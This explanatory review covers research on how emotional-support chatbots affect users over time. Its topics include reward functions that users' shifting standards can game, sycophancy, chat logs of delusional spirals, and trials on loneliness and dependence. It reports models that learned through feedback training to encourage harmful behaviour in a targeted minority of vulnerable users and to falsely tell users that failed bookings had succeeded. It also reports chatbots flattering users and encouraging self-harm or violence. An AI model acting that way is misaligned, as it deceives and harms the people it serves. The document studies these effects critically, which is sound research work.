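A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how much the timing matters. An app talks to a user every evening and can either soothe her or coach her in a skill. Soothing adds 2 points to her mood each evening. Coaching adds 1 point at first, and 0.1 more with each session as she gets better at the skill. After n evenings, soothing has added 2n points and coaching has added n + 0.05n(n − 1).

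| Evening | Soothing, that evening | Coaching, that evening | Soothing, total | Coaching, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 2 | 2.0 | 22 | 16.5 |
| 21 | 2 | 3.0 | 42 | 42.0 |
| 22 | 2 | 3.1 | 44 | 45.1 |
| 30 | 2 | 3.9 | 60 | 73.5 |

Anyone who compares single evenings at the start will choose soothing. Coaching's total doesn't exceed soothing's until day 22, and after 30 days the totals are 73.5 for coaching and 60 for soothing.

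Suppose the app alternates between coaching and soothing for ten evenings and then keeps whichever has the better average. Coaching has added an average of 1.2 points over its five sessions and soothing has added 2, so the app drops coaching. Because coaching improves only with practice, dropping it this early means the app never collects the evidence that would change the decision. Even a two-week trial with separate groups of users would favour soothing, by 28 points to 23.1 in total.

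The result depends on how fast the skill grows. If each session added only 0.02 points more than the last, coaching would not overtake soothing until day 102, and soothing would be the better choice over a single month. Nobody has measured the real rate for a chatbot, so the model doesn't show that coaching is better. It does show that an app which learns from one evening at a time could not determine whether coaching is better.

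### When the system changes the person who rates it

Scoring the whole month would solve the problem in this example if the user's standards stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when they change. In the paper's example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content about it, which might have horrified her when she made the request.

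To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the standard of judgement vary. In simplified form, let θₜ be the user's state of mind at time t, including any beliefs, preferences and emotions that affect her judgement, and let R(aₜ, θₜ) be her rating of action aₜ in that state. An action can change her next state of mind as well as her circumstances. If every rating counts as she gives it, the system maximises

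R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + R(a₃, θ₃) + …

It can raise this sum by acting better, or by moving her into a state of mind in which she is easier to please.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the warehouse packer rates help with her complaint at 0.5 each evening. She rates a soothing reply at −1 while she still wants the conveyor's guard back, but one such reply is enough to stop her minding about it, and she rates later ones at +2. Help scores higher over a single evening. Over three evenings, help scores 1.5, while soothing scores −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 and leaves the conveyor as dangerous as before.

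Here a longer time horizon leads to the worse choice, the opposite of its effect in the coaching example. Carroll and colleagues find that no time horizon removes the problem in every case. A longer one gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so, but it also makes the system account for delayed harms, such as the trust a website loses by showing clickbait.

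They also compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing standards should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | The system can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
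| The one she would have developed without the system | The system can't help her improve on that, and some influence still pays |
| The user's at each moment, with a ban on influencing her | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The user's about the next step only | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| A standard that someone has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change her |
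| Every standard she might come to hold, all of which must prefer the system to no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Judging by the user's initial standards has risks, even though it may look like the safest option. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. Serving his initial standards would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory that settles such questions.

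This analysis identifies which behaviour would score highest. It doesn't show that a model would discover that behaviour in training.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on that feedback and had it talk to the simulated users again.

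In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage them to do it. In another setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

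The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful replies. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while still giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not call the 2% gullible.

The safeguards worked only in part:

- Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the data.
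- Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.
- Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change.

When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful replies by citing the user's well-being. A company that read this reasoning might have been reassured.

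These experiments show that a model can learn through training to find a small group of exploitable users, but they do not measure how large that group is in real life. The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The models are also old by now, although larger ones, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems. For mood management, the most worrying detail is how the model picked its targets. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on most raters, whereas a companion chatbot with months of memory has much more information about its user.

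### What real users reward

Later research tested whether real people reward replies that may be bad for them. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models 11,587 requests for advice, accounts of conflicts and statements about harmful plans. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did (apparently meaning percentage points). In 2,000 conflicts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

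The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned either to endorse their actions or not to. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

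In the live conversations, participants also rated the endorsing chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A preference of that size might be hard to notice in one person, but training on a very large number of ratings can pick it up. People often called the endorsing replies "objective" or "fair". Telling them that an AI had written the reply did not protect their judgement, and neither did giving the reply a more machine-like tone.

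Cheng and colleagues found that replies that took the user's side were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The study didn't measure mood, but taking someone's side presumably quickly relieves the guilt that might have led them to apologise. An app that learned from users' ratings could come to favour such replies even if nobody designed it to flatter.

One limit of these results is that the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. The experiments also measured attitudes after a single exchange, and the models tested included GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Current models may flatter less, but people's preference for flattery doesn't depend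 on the model version.

### Chat logs from users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of sycophancy over thousands of messages. The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model is known. The researchers created 28 labels for user and chatbot behavior, such as "expresses romantic interest", and used a language model to apply them.

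All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking, for example about faster-than-light travel or the belief that a chatbot had become conscious. The chatbots often built on these ideas. They attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes explained away evidence against those ideas. One of the researchers, Jared Moore, told Stanford University (2026) that developers train chatbots to be "overly enthusiastic", which can destabilise users prone to delusion.

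In the study by Moore and colleagues, more than 70% of chatbot messages were labeled sycophantic. One passage gives more than 80%, but the chart and their own summary give the lower figure. The figure is hard to interpret because the labels count restating what the user said, which good listeners also do.

The replies to people in crisis are easier to judge. Two researchers read every user message that the software had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. A reply could be counted in more than one row of the table.

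| What the chatbot did | After suicidal or self-harm messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act, or pointed to outside help for self-harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or enabled it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper's text gives 17% for encouraging violence, but its chart and summary give 33.3%. In one case, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

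Acknowledging someone's pain is often the right start, and Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal thoughts can help people. But stopping there can be dangerous, and a system that learned only from how understood people felt would have little reason to take unwelcome steps, such as disagreeing with a plan or urging the person to call someone.

In the logs, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was conscious. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have had both longer and more intimate conversations. But a system that learned from conversation length would not distinguish cause from correlation, and could learn to produce more such messages.

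The study covered nineteen people who came forward because of harm, so it can't show how common such harm is. It also made no comparison with ordinary users, and its software's labels matched the researchers' majority view only 77.9% of the time. Ifländer and colleagues mistake the number of messages for the number of conversations. They also attribute these harms to systems optimising the objectives they were given, but the logs can't establish that because they don't show how companies trained the models.

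*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) makes the link between sycophancy and delusion more plausible. It uses a formal model to argue that a chatbot biased towards agreement can lead even a perfectly rational reasoner into false beliefs. If so, the users in the logs need not have been unusually gullible. Moore's group has since developed a test for such behaviour in chatbots, described in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026).

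### Training on long-run outcomes

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that the remedy is to change what training rewards. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment, with too little attention to later consequences. In their view, current training methods assume that such preferences reliably indicate what will benefit people over time. They suggest that long use may lead to dependence, a lower tolerance for disagreement and flattened emotion, which would take much longer to appear than the comfort that ratings capture at once. They want developers to follow people over days, months and years, and to use the findings to train and test models. Giving a model written principles reduces its reliance on ratings, but they note that this method still mostly judges one reply at a time.

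The history of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on video and social media sites, is a warning for AI systems that manage users' emotions. Early recommender systems aimed for clicks, views and likes. When companies saw that these were poor measures of users' interests, many switched to longer-term measures, mostly whether people kept using the site. But people can keep using a site because they are addicted to it, so a longer-term measure can also fail to reflect their interests.

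Even with a good measure, results are few and arrive slowly. Suppose 1,000 people use a mood app every evening for 180 days. If they rate each conversation, the company has 180,000 ratings, starting on day one. If it waits to see how people are doing at the end, it has 1,000 results, and by then it may have replaced the model. Each result also reflects everything else that happened to the person in those months, and doesn't show which of the 180 conversations made a difference. Long-term studies are hard to run on a large scale, and Denton and colleagues say the findings usually arrive too late to shape the model.

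Long-run training would also require more surveillance. Connecting a conversation in March with a person's mood in September requires storing records of both and linking them to the same person. Moore and colleagues say that chat logs are sensitive and private, and often cover only part of a person's use. A company could fill the gaps by collecting data on sleep, work and relationships, but it would then hold detailed records of people's lives during their worst months.

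The problem that Carroll and colleagues identified also remains, because a system rewarded for how satisfied people are after six months can use that time to change what satisfies them. Measures that don't depend on the user's own judgement, such as whether someone still sees friends, would be harder to game this way. But choosing them means deciding what a good life involves, and people and cultures disagree about that.

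Denton and colleagues accept that this raises a risk of paternalism. They don't want to replace people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of well-being, and they ask developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values. Stating this doesn't resolve the conflict between a user's immediate preferences and her well-being. If the presenter asks only for company on Wednesday night, an app might insist on coaching her because people who practise do better after six months. That may be true of the average user, but the app would still be ignoring her request.

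## Effects of repeated emotional support over weeks and months

Denton and colleagues asked developers to follow users for months instead of judging one reply at a time. Several academic teams have begun to do this by randomly assigning people to weeks of regular conversation with an AI system. The largest of these experiments lasted four weeks. Studies lasting a year or more have followed people who chose to use a companion chatbot, so it is hard to separate the chatbot's effects from those of whatever led them to use it.

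The main worry is that users become emotionally dependent, meaning that they keep needing a source of comfort and feel distressed without it, whether or not it still helps them. Someone can need a chatbot every evening and still be better off for using it, so researchers have to measure need and benefit separately.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but they can separate, as when a smoker craves cigarettes he no longer enjoys. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting also separate when people use AI that tries to befriend them.

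The researchers varied the AI's relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a social bond through, for example, claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. They did this using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes. Multiplying the pattern by a number, λ, sets its strength. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from λ = −1, which was cold and formal, through λ = 0, which behaved as usual, to λ = +1, which was the most eager to bond. Users can sometimes talk a chatbot out of written instructions, but a steering vector is harder to override.

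In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics, and to use a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. Almost nine in ten people finished each trial, an unusually high rate for studies of this length.

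The table compares the versions with λ above 0 to those with λ below 0. Each difference is in percentage points of the scale.

| What participants reported | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Found the AI likeable | +5.4 |
| Found the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Pleasantness of mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 |
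| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relied on the AI | +2.7 |
| Meant to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

These averages cover a month in which the effects weakened. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points, partly because participants had come to find the colder versions more engaging. The mood gain after conversations with the relationship-seeking versions also shrank, by 0.12 points per session, or a little over 2 points across the month.

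Sadness at the end of conversations (the study's measure of separation distress) rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect that impending loss more than a steadily growing attachment. Over the same period, the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. The excitement of a new friendship also wears off, but friends usually come to understand each other better.

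Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked when relationship-seeking was set to about λ = 0.5, and the most relationship-seeking version put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models and found that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28, with a rising trend since 2023. A company that tuned its chatbot to users' ratings would therefore tend to settle near the level that also produces the most attachment.

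Participants noticed when the model remembered them, but being remembered changed neither how much they liked it nor their well-being. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it adapted to them.

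#### Well-being after four weeks

Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being into an emotional health score, and questionnaires on loneliness and social connection into a social health score. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, with confidence intervals narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm.

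People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the emotional group scored at about the 48th percentile of the political group. This difference is too small for any one person to notice, but people seek emotional support to feel better.

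The researchers compared the month-long trial with the single-conversation trial to find out whether emotional conversations had done harm or merely failed to help. Emotional conversations made no difference in this comparison, while political ones seemed to improve emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations. This suggests that emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm, but the evidence is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, and the estimate of 0.09 is near the bottom of the published confidence interval, 0.08 to 0.25, rather than near the middle, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

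#### One more person in every 23

The team also looked at how each participant's liking and wanting of the AI changed. Both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. In 13.8%, people came to like the AI more without becoming sadder when conversations ended. The remaining 23.0% liked it less but wanted it more, a pattern Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency forming.

About one more person fell into this last group for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics had an effect of the same size. The combination of the two, which most resembles a companion chatbot, produced one extra case for every 11 people.

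A person could fit this profile by enjoying the chats slightly less each week and feeling slightly sadder as the study closed, so it is not a diagnosis. The trial stopped after a month and doesn't show whether the pattern continues. Still, four in a hundred would be millions of people for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### A month of daily ChatGPT conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day, and analysed data from 981 of them. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

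On average, participants were slightly less lonely after the month and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

In the best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the analysis accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, without one causing the other.

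The trial also had no very heavy users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, whereas some of the young adults in Ueda-Ballmer's report regularly spent hours talking to AI. The trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any that formed in the first few days.

The comparison of voice and text gives little support to the idea that a more human-sounding chatbot makes people more dependent. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. However, the expressive voice led people to use ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal usage therefore leaves out part of the voice's effect, and a product that encourages longer use could lose the advantage.

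Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent. Kirk and colleagues found in their trial that emotional conversations increased reliance. These findings seem to conflict, but the researchers asked different questions. Fang and colleagues measured distress and a sense of needing the chatbot, while Kirk and colleagues asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with it and acted on what it told them.

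A companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to detect emotional content in ordinary conversations on the platform. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of this content. Averages across all users, or across study participants asked to chat for five minutes a day, can easily miss what happens to this group.

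### Choosing AI again

In much of the research that rates AI support above human support, participants either don't know the source or can't choose it. In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. About 70% chose the AI in the first experiment and 63% in the second. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of preference.

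Among the 944 people in the final analysis, those who had chosen AI and got it found the conversation more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human but got AI generally rated it no better than human support, although they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups. The difference apparently came from people's expectations, so ratings from a companion app's customers will overstate how well it would suit everyone else.

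Talking to AI also made people more willing to talk to it again, whatever their initial preference. Of those who had talked to AI, 70.1% said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Part of the gap came from disappointment with the human listeners, because people who had asked for a human reported less emotional support than they had expected. These listeners were untrained strangers, and a good friend would probably have done better.

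Shi and colleagues returned to the OpenAI and MIT trial to find out whether such a shift lasts longer than five minutes. Before and after the month, its 981 participants had said whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a human for discussing personal issues, and they could pick both.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
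|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

After a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, far more people would still choose a human than AI, but the gap had narrowed from 51 percentage points to 29. Daily use alone did not have this effect, since preferences hardly changed in the group that had non-personal conversations.

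The groups differed at the start by more than random assignment would normally produce. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 reached the final analysis, and those uncomfortable discussing personal matters with an AI may have been more likely to leave the personal group. The analysis adjusted for people's initial preferences, but it can't show how those who left would have changed. Participants also reported what they would do, and nobody checked whom they actually talked to.

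Personal conversations were associated with both lower dependence scores and a stronger preference for AI in the same trial. A person can come to prefer a chatbot without feeling distress when it is unavailable. A company that looked only for distress would miss this change in preference, which may matter more to the user's friends.

### Time with other people

Researchers call it social displacement when a technology takes over time or tasks that people would otherwise share with each other. If the presenter tells a chatbot about her talk on Wednesday night, she may not phone her sister.

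Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found a small shift in that direction after a single conversation. They asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with a chatbot that agreed with them or a neutral one. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough, and they expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand.

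The same team then followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, with a conversation every other day for those assigned to a chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people. Three weeks may be too short for lower satisfaction to change behaviour, or the drop may be too small to matter. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this difference was only 0.13 points for those with the agreeable one.

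#### Taking AI away

Another way to study displacement is to stop people using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked access to 36 services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for two weeks. These participants also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

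Some participants who gave up ChatGPT described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues instead. Most participants had used it mainly for practical tasks, so AI may reduce human contact even when users aren't looking for company. However, 42.3% of the comments on social life reported little or no change.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Because the ban covered all AI use, the experiment also can't show what would happen if people stopped only their emotional conversations with AI.

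#### A year with Character.AI

The longest survey is of users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users, and 439 of them again about a year later.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. At the second survey, people who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the analysis accounted for time spent with others, chatbot use had no significant link to well-being. This is consistent with chatbot use displacing in-person contact, but the indirect link was weak. A difference of one standard deviation in chatbot use corresponded to a difference of only about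 0.02 standard deviations in well-being through in-person contact.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use and well-being, the two things it was supposed to link. A man who loses his job might stop seeing his colleagues, become low and start talking to a chatbot. His answers would fit the displacement theory even though the chatbot caused none of his troubles. The analysis adjusted for well-being at the start, but not for anything that happened during the year.

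Dropout also makes the findings less certain. The survey lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the platform that recruited them. Of the roughly 478 who could still be reached, 439 responded. Those who returned had initially used chatbots less and had lower well-being than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to the heaviest users. Among those who returned, 108 people, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots entirely, so continued use was not inevitable.

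To avoid the limits of surveys, researchers led by Aalto University compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, from the year before and the year after they first mentioned it. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from HIIT, a Finnish research institute, reports that these users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking than those of similar users.

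Matching users on their earlier posts is a sensible method, but it can't account for a sudden bereavement or break-up. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had turned to a chatbot at such a time. Some of the later distress may therefore come from the event that led them to use Replika.

### Relief from loneliness

Some experiments find that chatbots help with loneliness. The best known, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026), measured short-term effects. Longer experiments have mostly not found a lasting benefit.

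One study assigned 296 first-year university students to text another student they didn't know, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and eased negative mood more than journaling did, but it didn't reduce loneliness any more than journaling. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that a chatbot gives people nobody to care for in return. That would fit the evidence that helping others manage their feelings can also benefit the helper.

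In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. This result counts against strong claims of benefit or harm, though the sample is too small to rule out small effects.

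Within the Replika group, people with a stronger wish for company saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more. The measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so it does not show whether these people were worse off, though commentators sometimes treat the finding as a warning.

The findings on loneliness conflict less than they seem to. A conversation with a chatbot can make someone feel better that evening, as it did for the students who talked to Sam and for many participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Loneliness questionnaires measure something more durable, such as whether people have anyone they feel close to, and a chatbot seems to change that very little in a few weeks.

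### Attachment, habit and addiction

Several studies show that people grow attached to chatbots. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. Some used AI as usual, and others spent at least ten minutes a day using an assigned chatbot for social and emotional purposes. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the group with assigned chatbots. But the researchers had suggested, among other activities, that this group try to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so some participants may have reported attachment because they followed this suggestion.

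Addiction is a stronger claim with weaker evidence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis. Researchers have mostly borrowed criteria from gambling, gaming and internet use, so their results depend on the cutoffs they choose. One survey in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* classed 76% of 1,000 users as having light to moderate dependence, a category broad enough to include people with nothing wrong.

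Researchers who followed up with participants after a study ended have not found chatbots especially habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's experiment, word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. In the student experiment, those who had texted another person were the most likely to continue. Chatbots that people choose for themselves may be harder to give up than ones assigned to them in a study.

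Kirk and colleagues also do not call their results addiction. People with severe addictions pursue something despite clear harm, and larger doses usually strengthen the dependence, whereas the most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off. The researchers think a better description may be displacement, in which a mildly rewarding habit takes up time that could go to something more useful. For most users, that seems the most accurate reading of the evidence so far.

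However, average results can hide serious problems in a minority of users. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on research that found some people use chatbots in ways that resemble addiction and affect their daily lives. A small trial in the general population might include only one or two such people, or none.

### When a companion changes

A company can change a chatbot's character for every user with one update. In 2023 the makers of Replika removed its erotic role play, which had been part of some users' relationships with their companions. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* discusses a study of reactions on a Reddit forum, where users described grief, anger, distress and a sense of loss. The article compares these reactions to withdrawal.

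Those reactions show how real the attachment felt, but they don't show that the relationship had been harmful, since people also grieve when a friend moves away or a pet dies. The forum posts can't show how common such grief was, because users who hardly noticed the change had little reason to post. The researchers also could not measure how long the distress lasted in people who stopped posting.

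At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who left without a goodbye. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, though that comparison was not randomized.

Among people who said goodbye to the AI, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. An update that suddenly makes a familiar companion formal could therefore hurt people more than if it had been formal from the start. This is a guess, because nobody in the trial saw a warm AI turn cold.

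According to Harvard D3, the psychologist Julian De Freitas distinguishes between secure and dysfunctional attachment to AI. Reliable support can be good for people, but an AI companion that responds inconsistently may make them anxious. On this view, part of the danger is depending on something that another party can change or withdraw, even if the support itself is helpful.

### Whether people lose their own coping skills

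None of these studies tested the common worry that people who use AI to calm down every night will forget how to calm themselves. The worry is plausible, because regular reassurance leaves people less reason to practise. The studies measured loneliness, attachment, mood and preferences, but none gave participants a new problem to handle alone after weeks of AI support.

The closest evidence comes from a study by Zhao and colleagues, in which people went without AI for either one day or two weeks. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group felt more competent than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations, and more in control of their own choices. But most of these people had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so they may have felt more capable at work without being any better at handling distress. The difference was also absent at the end of the ban and appeared only in the later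 survey, which fewer people completed. Skills might return slowly, or the late result might be due to chance.

In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 students in Singapore spent five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings writing a journal, in random order. Their self-esteem was higher after the journaling than after the chatbot conversations. The researchers took no measurements beforehand, so journaling may have raised self-esteem or the chatbot may have lowered it. Self-esteem is also only loosely related to coping.

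A trial that compared reassuring chatbots with skill-teaching ones, then withdrew both, could also test whether users lose coping skills if it included a group with no chatbot. Researchers could record how people felt after their next setback and what they did about it, such as whether they asked for help, or whether they prepared for a difficult conversation or avoided it. Without such a study, loss of coping skills is a reasonable concern, but its size is unknown.

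### Who is most at risk

Fang and colleagues looked for traits that predicted worse results in the OpenAI and MIT trial. People who had used companion chatbots before and people who trusted ChatGPT more became more emotionally dependent on it. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others and people who avoid their own emotions ended up lonelier. These findings are exploratory. The team tested many traits, so some links may have arisen by chance, and it asked about trust only at the end, when dependence could already have increased trust.

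Vannoy and colleagues note that loneliness and isolation may make people especially prone to overreliance. But lonely people also have the most to gain from company, and a trial's average result can hide benefits to some participants and harm to others. Almost none of the evidence here comes from people with serious mental illness.

That gap matters most for psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue from clinical observations that intensive chatbot use can in rare cases contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. Their paper is a viewpoint article and, like the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, it can't show how often this happens. The danger they describe can seriously harm a person within days, unlike the slow process of seeing less of one's friends.

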